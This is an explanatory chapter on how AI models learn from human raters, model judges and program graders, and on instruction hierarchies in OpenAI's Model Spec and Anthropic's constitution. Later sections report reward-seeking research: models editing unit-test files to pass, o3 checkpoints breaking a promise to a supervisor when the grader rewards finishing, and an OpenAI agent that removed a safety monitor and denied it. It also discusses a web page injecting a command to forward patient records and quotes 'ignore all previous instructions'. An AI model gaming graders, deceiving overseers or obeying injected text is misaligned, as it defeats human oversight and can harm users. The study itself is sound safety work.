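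1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match it.
3. Work out the likely answers again, giving more accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

With three raters, simple algebra shows why this can work. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two raters who make mistakes independently, and a₁₂ the share of questions on which they agree. Then

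2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies, so the accuracies can be estimated without knowing any correct answers. Suppose the pharmacist agrees with each of two casual raters on 61% of questions, and the casual raters agree with each other on 53%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.22, 0.22 and 0.06. If p is the pharmacist's accuracy, then (2p − 1)² = 0.22 × 0.22 / 0.06 ≈ 0.81, so p is about 95%.

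The method needs several raters to judge the same items. OpenAI saved money on InstructGPT by having only one contractor judge most comparisons, which leaves little overlap between raters. The method also assumes that most raters do better than chance, since the agreement rates would be the same if everyone were wrong as often as they are now right. Above all, it assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If most raters believe that antibiotics cure flu, the method will rate them as accurate and a pharmacist who disagrees as careless.

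Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, estimate β more directly. They have each rater judge the same pair many times and measure P, the share of times the rater picks the worse item. Then

β × gap = ln((1 − P) / P)

A rater who is wrong 5% of the time scores 2.9, and one who is wrong 38% of the time scores 0.5. The ratio of these scores gives the ratio of their β values even if nobody knows the size of the gap, though someone has to know which item is better. In simulations with two raters whose true values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a nearly random rater from a good one, but perhaps not to rank two good ones. Real people would remember a pair they had already judged, so a developer would have to use many pairs with similar gaps.

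A single β for each person is a simplification. As Liu and colleagues note, a rater may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others, and newer models let β vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

### Deciding whom to ask

Human judgements are expensive, which is one reason developers also use models as raters. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide when to pay for another judgement and which rater should make it.

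Freedman and colleagues, who call raters "teachers", set this up as a hidden utility bandit. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. In the hidden utility version, the player can't see the payouts even after winning them. The player is a program, and at each step it either pulls a machine's arm, which produces an item of unknown value, or asks a rater which of two items is better. Each rater has a known β and a price. Asking improves the program's later choices, but uses a step and may cost money.

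In the main test, the program recommends research conferences to a student. There are three types of paper, with relevance scores of 8, 5 and 1, and each of three conferences has a different mix. The program can ask three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. The researchers' algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, tracks the probability of each possible set of scores. It simulates what might follow from each action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

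The researchers ran the algorithm on 20 versions of this problem, 25 times each. It earned more than simpler methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It asked fewer questions at the start but continued to ask occasionally. When the algorithm could choose when to ask but was given a random professor each time, it earned less and typically failed to identify the best conference.

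These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit for a real team of raters. In this test, a professor picked at random is useless or nearly so two times out of three, and the simpler methods relied on the professor with β = 0.01, whose answers are barely better than chance. The choice of rater should matter less when all the raters are fairly competent.

In a second experiment, the "raters" were COVID-19 tests in a simulated vaccine trial, from cheap symptom surveys (β = 0.36) to expensive laboratory tests (β = 2.54). The algorithm found the best vaccine while paying for few tests. A method that never tested anyone earned slightly more on average because it avoided the cost of testing, but it never learned which vaccine worked best.

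The algorithm works only on small problems, where it can track every possible set of values. For a reward model with billions of parameters, developers would need approximations that Freedman and colleagues haven't built. The algorithm also assumes that all raters want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they recognise it. The researchers warn that if estimates of β correlate with education or cultural background, the algorithm could query some groups too rarely and miss what they know.

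A less reliable rater can be more informative than the most reliable one. In the conference problem, choosing well requires knowing the size of the gaps between paper types as well as their order. If the best type scored 6 instead of 8, the order would be the same, but a different conference would come out ahead. A perfectly reliable rater picks the better item every time, however large the gap, so their choices don't show its size. A less reliable rater makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so the size can be inferred from how often they are wrong.

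Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation helps to estimate a number, quantifies the trade-off. For one rater's answer about one gap, it equals β²P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the rater picks the better answer. At a gap of 1, the pharmacist's answer provides 0.41 units and a casual rater's provides 0.06. At a gap of 3, the pharmacist is almost never wrong, so the figure falls to 0.001, while the casual rater's answer still provides 0.04.

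Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, tested this on a restaurant recommendation task with 21 simulated raters, whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing the rater expected to reduce the program's error most worked better than always asking the most reliable one. Reliable raters (high β) were most useful at first, for settling which restaurant was better, and less reliable ones (lower β) were most useful later, for estimating by how much. But this works only if β is known and mistakes follow the choice model. For example, a rater who tends to prefer longer answers would mislead the program about how much better one answer is than another.

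In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) modelled raters whose reliability depends on the question. They used four simulated raters, each specialising in different situations, to train programs to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk. Asking the most expert rater for each question, instead of a random one, raised the average score from 396 to 756 on the first task and from 259 to 890 on the second, although scores on the first varied widely over the five runs. This doesn't contradict Barnett and colleagues, because Daniels-Koch and Freedman were comparing expert choice with random choice. Their program also knew each rater's true expertise, which developers can't know about real people. A medical company could still make a reasonable start by sending questions about doses to pharmacists and asking patients which explanation is easier to follow.

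### Judgements that shift during a session

A rater's standards can also change over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If raters make a share f of judgements in this state, and it changes the chance of preferring the comforting answer by δ, the average preference moves from p₀ to

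p₀ + fδ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift, because the shift is always in the same direction.

The reward model turns this into an advantage of about 0.12 for the comforting answer, which reinforcement learning can then magnify. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(advantage / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for differing from the earlier model. At λ = 0.1, if the two answers were equally likely before training, the comforting one would end up with a probability of about 77% and the other with about 23%.

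Nobody has shown that this happens to people who compare model answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose it as a hypothesis and give a plan for testing it, and most of the evidence they cite on strain comes from content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts. If it happens, raters with the same employer and schedule may well shift together. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

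OpenAI's paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes a check for "labeler drift", a gradual change in raters' criteria. In most batches, OpenAI included comparisons between the same two kinds of summary, one from a baseline model and one from the reference set, and recorded how often raters preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check could miss a change that happens every afternoon, since a batch may mix early and late work. To catch that, developers could repeat some comparisons at the start and end of a shift, and shuffle the rest so that distressing prompts don't all come late in the day.

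### Telling errors from differences in values

Raters may disagree because they want different things, as well as because some are better at identifying the better answer. Freedman and colleagues point out that three influential studies treated all feedback as coming from one person, although raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

The rate at which raters disagree doesn't show why they disagree. Suppose one of two answers is better and each rater recognises it 84% of the time. Two raters will agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 73%, about the rate among InstructGPT's raters. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people want a short answer and 16% want a detailed one. Two raters picked at random will again agree 73% of the time. Training the raters more could help in the first case, but in the second it would only teach the minority to hide what they want.

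Disagreement between raters can mix differences in judgment with mistakes, as one of OpenAI's summarisation examples shows. A woman who was about to shop for a wedding dress had posted online about her anxiety. One summary captured the general situation but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. They may all have noticed the error and disagreed about how much it mattered, or some may have missed it.

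Asking the same rater again after a few weeks would help distinguish careless mistakes from values, since mistakes should vary while values should mostly stay the same. But a false belief can be as stable as a value, so questions of fact also need an outside check. Written reasons, like those in Community Alignment, can show whether a rater noticed a mistake. Raters can also agree and still be wrong. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* cites research in which human feedback underrepresented factual errors and favoured assertive answers. If most raters share such a tendency, averaging their answers will preserve it.

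Treating a divided population as one person gives a misleading result even with unlimited data. Suppose 60% of people think answer A is much better than B, with a reward gap of 3, and 40% think the opposite just as strongly. With β = 1, raters choose A 59% of the time. A standard reward model learns a gap of about 0.4, as if everyone found the answers nearly equal, although nobody does. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof that no single choice model of this kind can represent a mixture of different models.

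### Combining answers when values differ

Liu and colleagues argue that developers first have to decide whether to estimate the average preference, the preferences of particular groups, those of each individual, or some compromise, a choice they can't settle by collecting more data.

The simplest option is to follow the majority, as standard reward models roughly do. It is cheap, needs only one judgement per comparison, and gives every user the same model. This is reasonable when most disagreement is error or the stakes are low. But training can turn a modest majority into near-uniform behaviour. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward model learns an advantage of 0.41 for A, and at λ = 0.1 two answers that began equally likely end up with probabilities of 98% and 2%. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* adds that once developers have merged the labels, training rewards a decisive choice equally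 whether the raters agreed or were split. It recommends publishing each rater's answers. The developers of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, originally published only averages but have since released the individual answers.

Developers can instead train separate models, or one model that adapts to the user's group or personal preferences. The grieving user could then get a religious or a secular reply without anyone else losing out. But each version has less data to train on, and someone still has to decide which groups get one. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers suggested this approach in 2022, but noted that such models could still affect people outside the groups they serve. The approach also works poorly for facts, since a safe dose doesn't depend on what a patient's community prefers.

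A third option is to keep individual judgements and combine them by an explicit rule, such as a vote with stated weights. Suppose 90 members of the public and 10 people with a particular illness compare two ways of describing it. Description A appeals to 60% of the public but only 10% of the patients. If everyone counts equally, A wins by 55 votes to 45. If the patients together get half the total weight, B wins with 65%. The InstructGPT researchers thought that extra weight might be right when a text disproportionately affects a minority. An explicit rule lets outsiders see the weights and object to them, which they can't do when the weights depend on who happened to answer a job advertisement. But this approach needs enough raters from each group, and someone has to choose the rule. Freedman and colleagues regard that choice as an open problem in social choice theory, the study of how to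 combine many people's preferences into one decision.

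## Using models and programs as raters

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers leave much of the rating to other models and to programs. A model can compare far more answers than human raters can, and a program can check a number almost instantly. This also gives influence to people who never see the answers, such as those who write the rating instructions.

### From a written standard to a reward

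Researchers call a model that rates outputs a judge. Training with a judge usually has four steps:

1. People write a standard, such as a list of principles or a rubric (a set of criteria with points attached).
2. The model in training writes several answers to each prompt.
3. The judge reads the standard, the prompt and the answers, then picks the better of two answers or scores each one.
4. The developers fit a reward model to the judge's choices, or use its scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

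With a rubric, the reward for an answer is

r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where cᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the number of points for that criterion. Suppose the medical assistant's rubric gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol, and 2 for a kind tone. A curt answer with the right dose scores 5, and so does a kind, cautious answer with the wrong dose. Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will teach the assistant that these answers are equally good.

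Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an influential early version of this approach. Models used written principles to criticise and rewrite their own answers, and to choose between answers. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the constitution that Anthropic published in May 2023 drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the company's own research. Anthropic used the principles to generate training data, not to describe how Claude would end up behaving.

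In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that list with a long constitution that explains the reasons for the values the company wants Claude to have. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority, so any other training should be consistent with it.

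It is hard to say who the teacher is in such a system. The people who write the standard choose the values, but the judge determines what "honest" or "helpful" means for a particular answer, and the people whose data trained the judge influenced how it applies those words. At Anthropic these groups overlap, because the company also collected feedback on the constitution from earlier Claude models. If rewriting the standard to require something different barely changes the rankings, but switching to another company's judge changes them a lot, the judge is the stronger teacher.

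In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed the written standard. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, answered questions that were mostly about itself, then gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. All 60 training runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended very differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one sounded like a Party loyalist, and another praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and it included no runs with a written standard for comparison. Still, it shows how far a model can drift when its own changing judgement is the only source of reward.

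### Biases in model judges

Language models can be very accurate judges of narrow questions. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), seven language models judged whether short texts expressed a liking for owls, and their majority verdict matched a human annotator's on 339 of 340 texts.

Judging overall quality is harder. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured long answers or changed their choice when the answers swapped places. Judges also tend to prefer their own outputs. This self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may be better.

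The choice model for human raters shows why some biases are easier to correct than others. Suppose the judge wrote answer A and someone else wrote B. When A comes first,

log-odds that A wins = g + p + s

where g is the true difference in quality, p is a bonus for coming first and s is a bonus for being the judge's own work. When A comes second, the log-odds are g − p + s. Averaging the two removes p but leaves s. If the answers are equally good, with p = 1 and s = 0.5, A wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. After the correction, A still wins 62% of the time.

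To measure s, developers need an outside estimate of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared a judge's scores for its own answers with scores from three "gold" judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also swapped the order of answers and limited their length. They found that self-preference depends partly on the style of the answers and on the judge's post-training data, and that changing either can reduce it. But the gold judges are models too, so this method can miss a preference that all of them share.

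A model can rate its own answers highly without preferring them to other answers. Before training, Zhong's model gave a single clear number in only 71 of 248 ratings of its own answers, and 42 of the 71 were 9, the top mark. It didn't rate anyone else's answers, so it may just have been a generous rater. If a medical company uses a model as a judge, a few hundred comparisons by pharmacists would be a better check on that judge, particularly if they included wrong answers written in the judge's style.

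### Programs that check answers

Programs avoid these biases when an answer has a property that code can test. They can compare a final number with a known solution, check that an answer has the required format, or run unit tests, which check whether code gives the expected outputs. A program always gives identical answers the same score, but it scores only what its author thought to check. It could confirm that the medical assistant wrote "4 grams" without accounting for the liver disease the patient had mentioned.

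Even a grader that checks only for correctness can teach a model to follow other people's suggestions. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a model with about 500 million parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

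The researchers call this trait hitchhiking, because training spreads a trait that the reward doesn't target. They describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read from the answer itself,

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely.

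Suppose a model can't do the arithmetic, and it follows the suggestion 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three options at random. If suggestions are right half the time, the model's other answers are right one time in six. Suppose a training step then multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.14 and of each wrong answer by 0.94. Answers that follow the suggestion become 1.04 times as likely on average, so their share rises from 40% to 41.6%. If suggestions were right only a quarter of the time, following them would be no better than guessing, and the share wouldn't change.

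For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance equals the share of answers with the trait times those answers' average proportional gain in probability, here 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. A trait that never appears therefore can't spread this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule, which multiplies a behaviour's frequency by its average advantage under the reward. This product predicted how behaviours changed during reinforcement learning better than their frequency before training did. The developers used such predictions to choose filters and reward changes that reduced unwanted behaviours, such as unnecessary formatting.

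### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model that helps train another often writes training text as well as ranking answers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait without mentioning it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, as described in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), Cloud's team gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also passed through numbers, even after the team removed those with negative associations.

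In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model or to be closely matched in behaviour. A short calculation shows why shared starting parameters matter when the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J be a table of how each parameter affects the output for some prompt. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. In the simplest form of training, a step of size η towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd. The dot product of this change with d is

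d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

This can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. The calculation doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will pass to the student, and it doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because that teacher has the same parameters as the student.

Content filters miss the effect because they look for words or meanings, while the signal lies in small choices between equally acceptable numbers or phrases. Gisler and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They kept only the paraphrases that a model scored as most faithful and that contained no words linked to the teacher's favorite animal. A second judge later rejected only about 2% of a sample of those. Students trained on paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher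 still chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and much smaller for elephants and wolves, while the result for owls could have been chance.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase insults about their favourite animals. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and the preference for eagles rose by 12.8. A developer who read this training data would probably expect the opposite effect.

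*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested other filtering methods, which estimate which examples or tokens cause the trait, with mixed results. Removing just 10% of the examples sometimes prevented much of the effect. The best method removed tokens on which teachers with different traits would make different predictions. To find these tokens, a developer needs the other teachers for comparison, and so has to know roughly what trait to look for.

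The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model, and it depended on the add-on's size and the system prompt. At one add-on size, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when it was empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. These results concern open models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the results with GPT-4.1 nano also depend on LoRA.

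A trait can last through many rounds of training. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to express a love of owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences the fine-tuned one generated, and repeated this for ten generations. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% after one step and to 21.1% by the tenth. None of 300 answers from the original model mentioned owls. The researchers chose two of their three chains of models because much of the teacher's output passed the filter, so other teachers might give lower rates.

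With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers. A behavioural test with the wrong prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait. Using a teacher with a different base model may reduce the risk but doesn't remove it. Vo and colleagues cite later work in which traits passed between different architectures through ordinary language. The teacher wrote the training text in all these experiments, so they don't show how much a judge can pass on by ranking answers alone.

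### What models learn about their graders

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that tries to do what they want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

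Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents said that OpenAI's automated grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies followed the grader, the first would use single quotation marks and the second would use double. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of simply putting the claims in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise a test.

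Describing only the grader's preference didn't work, because models tended to assume that users or leaders wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader could therefore also be trying to please them. The researchers tested the contrastive version on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, after training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leaders. The test usually identified whom each copy had been trained to please, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks.

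Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They tested three harmless choices of coding style, using conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later models sided more with the grader. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later models had not become more responsive to every authority described in the documents.

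The effect also extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Training stage | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

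The researchers usually measure such gaps in log-odds, which allow a fairer comparison when one rate is close to 0% or 100%. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late model's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so the documents behind that figure didn't make it much less honest. The larger change came when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

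Training on flawed program graders seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Redwood Research rewarded two models for code that passed unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. On one style choice in short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

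These experiments don't show that OpenAI's released o3 would break the same promise. They came from a single run and tested unfinished versions without the safety training that might change this behaviour. Most of the tasks were short coding exercises, and fine-tuning on the documents could have changed the models in other ways. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 are public models, but their gaps of 33 and 2 points are weaker evidence than the changes after training, because a gap can partly reflect how convincing the documents about each authority were. The changes after training compare two versions of a model that were given the same documents.

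The result may not hold for every developer's training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning with program graders, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result can come from documents that don't work well on a new model. Alternatively, Olmo's training may have given reward-seeking less of an advantage.

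### Why reward-seeking might spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Such measurements would help test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL*, for example, uses a toy model to explore one possible explanation, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

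If 1,000 training steps are divided equally among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 100 steps of practice. With 100 kinds of task, it gets 10. A habit of working out what the grader checks could help on every kind, so it gets up to 1,000 steps in either case. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

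Doing what the user asked is also useful in every environment where the grader rewards it, so varied training doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over good behaviour. A reward-seeking model gains an advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something else, such as code that passes a faulty test.

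## Ranking the instructions in a prompt

Once a model is in use, anyone who can write into its prompt can try to direct it, and they may want different things. The company that runs the medical assistant may want short answers, while the patient wants long ones. A web page in the prompt may also contain a stranger's command. Model developers publish rules about whose instructions count, and must then train their models to follow them.

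### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its rules for ranking instructions the chain of command. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. The table lists the levels from highest to lowest.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The *Model Spec* and its detailed policies | Nobody |
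| System | The *Model Spec* and OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | Developer messages and some defaults | OpenAI; developers can change the defaults |
| User | User messages and some defaults | OpenAI and developers; users can change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults only | Anyone, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own replies, quoted or untrusted text | Does not apply |

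No message carries root authority, so even a system message from OpenAI can't override a root rule. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. User-level defaults are harder to override than guidelines. Truthfulness is a user-level default, so a user who wants something else has to ask for it explicitly. Avoiding swear words is a guideline, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override it.

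To apply the ranking, the model first collects the instructions in the *Model Spec* and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It then sets aside any that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. It leaves out quoted text, images and tool results unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them authority. It also leaves out its own earlier replies, which is sensible because developers can fill the assistant role with text the model never wrote. Lower-ranked text also shouldn't change how the model interprets a higher-ranked rule, so a patient can't cancel the company's rules by typing "ignore all previous instructions".

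OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The rule on controlling side effects, such as deleting files nobody asked the model to delete, moved from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. This may change little in practice, since users already had a lot of control over side effects. OpenAI also added a root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Another addition prohibits the model from getting round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step.

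### Anthropic's principals

Claude's constitution ranks parties rather than message types. Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals: Anthropic, the operators who build on Claude, and users. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, but this is not a strict hierarchy.

Claude should treat an operator like a relatively trusted employer. If an operator gives an odd restriction, Claude should generally follow it as long as it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Claude should trust a user as it would an adult member of the public. Anthropic gets the most trust, but Claude should still refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, and it should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

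A party's status depends on its role in the conversation. An Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt acts as an operator, and an AI agent that gives Claude tasks can be an operator or a user.

Everyone else is a non-principal, including other people in the conversation and other AI agents. Anthropic says Claude should treat instructions from them, and from documents, search results and tool outputs, as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but it can take their presence into account when working out what the user wants. Claude should still treat non-principals with ordinary decency. When it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

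Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, the medical assistant should not follow the web page's instruction to forward a patient's records, because the page's author is not a principal.

### Where strict ranking and judgement part ways

Suppose the company that runs the assistant has written "discuss only appointments", and a patient types that they have crushing chest pain. If the assistant went only by a ranking of roles, it would put the company above the patient and offer an appointment. A person using judgement would conclude that the company never meant the rule to cover emergencies. Anthropic's constitution has Claude point users to emergency services when life is at risk, whatever the operator has written. OpenAI's rules can lead to the same answer, since the model should follow the intent of an instruction as well as its wording.

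Cases are harder when the company's intent is clear but bad for the patient. The company might tell the assistant to recommend its own painkiller and never mention that a cheaper one contains the same drug. In a strict order, the assistant obeys unless a higher-ranked rule forbids it. In a judgement-based order, the assistant weighs the business reason against the harm to the patient, and two models, or one model on two occasions, might decide differently.

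OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a chain of command. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. OpenAI therefore does not want its models to autonomously pursue its goal of benefiting humanity. Written rules also let outsiders tell a fault from a deliberate choice and debate the choice. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe," the model would decide for itself which content to refuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business.

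Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can lead to bad results. Anthropic also worries about what else a model learns from a narrow rule. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to put protecting itself from blame ahead of meeting people's needs. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic offer some support, since training on reasoned advice carried over to new situations better than training on examples close to the test.

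People can argue with an assistant that relies on judgement to rank instructions. A stranger who invents a convincing emergency may persuade it to release records, while an assistant that follows a strict ranking would ignore the story. But with a strict ranking, a mistake near the top affects every conversation below it.

OpenAI has moved some way towards relying on its models' judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its October 2026 announcement, explains that models need to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. But the new version limits what models may use that judgement for. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually think as the user's decision. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast with Claude's constitution, which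 emphasises character, has if anything widened. That seems right about who makes the final decision, although OpenAI and Anthropic now ask their models for much the same skill in working out what people mean.

### The conflict rule

In *IH-Challenge*, their study of training on the instruction hierarchy, Guo and colleagues give the strict order an exact form. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in order (system, developer, user, tool), and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy role i's instructions. Then

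Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each role can narrow the set of allowed responses, but only if at least one response remains. For example, the system message might require JSON, a data format that puts text inside quotation marks, while the other roles add other requirements.

| Role | Instruction | Anything left? | Allowed responses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
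| System | Answer in valid JSON | Yes | Any valid JSON |
| Developer | Include the word "kiwi" | Yes | JSON that contains "kiwi" |
| User | Name a fruit rich in vitamin C, in plain prose without quotation marks | No | No change |
| Tool | Write in French | Yes | JSON in French that contains "kiwi" |

The user's request for prose fails because any JSON that contains a word must also contain quotation marks. But the literal rule also discards the user's question, because the question and the request for prose belong to the same set C. A reply that contained "kiwi" but named no fruit rich in vitamin C would therefore satisfy the rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* avoids this by ranking each instruction separately, so the model can drop the request for prose, keep the question, and answer {"fruit": "kiwi"}.

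The last row shows a more serious problem. French is compatible with everything above it, so under the literal rule the tool result decides the language of the answer. Under the *Model Spec*, a tool result has no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. If nobody has explicitly forbidden the medical assistant to forward records, forwarding them is among the allowed responses, and the literal rule would have the assistant obey the web page. A source ranked last still controls whatever the others have left open. Developers can fix the rule by not letting tool results narrow the allowed responses unless a higher role has given them authority. Guo and colleagues in effect apply this stricter standard in their tests of hidden commands in tool results, since the model passes only if it ignores the command.

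The formula also doesn't cover two conflicting instructions from the same role. OpenAI gives priority to the later one, so a patient who asks for English and then for Spanish should get Spanish.

### Training a model to follow the ranking

A written ranking doesn't by itself change what a model does. A week before the new *Model Spec* came out, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its rules because training can lag behind a revision of the rules, training can't cover every situation, and a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

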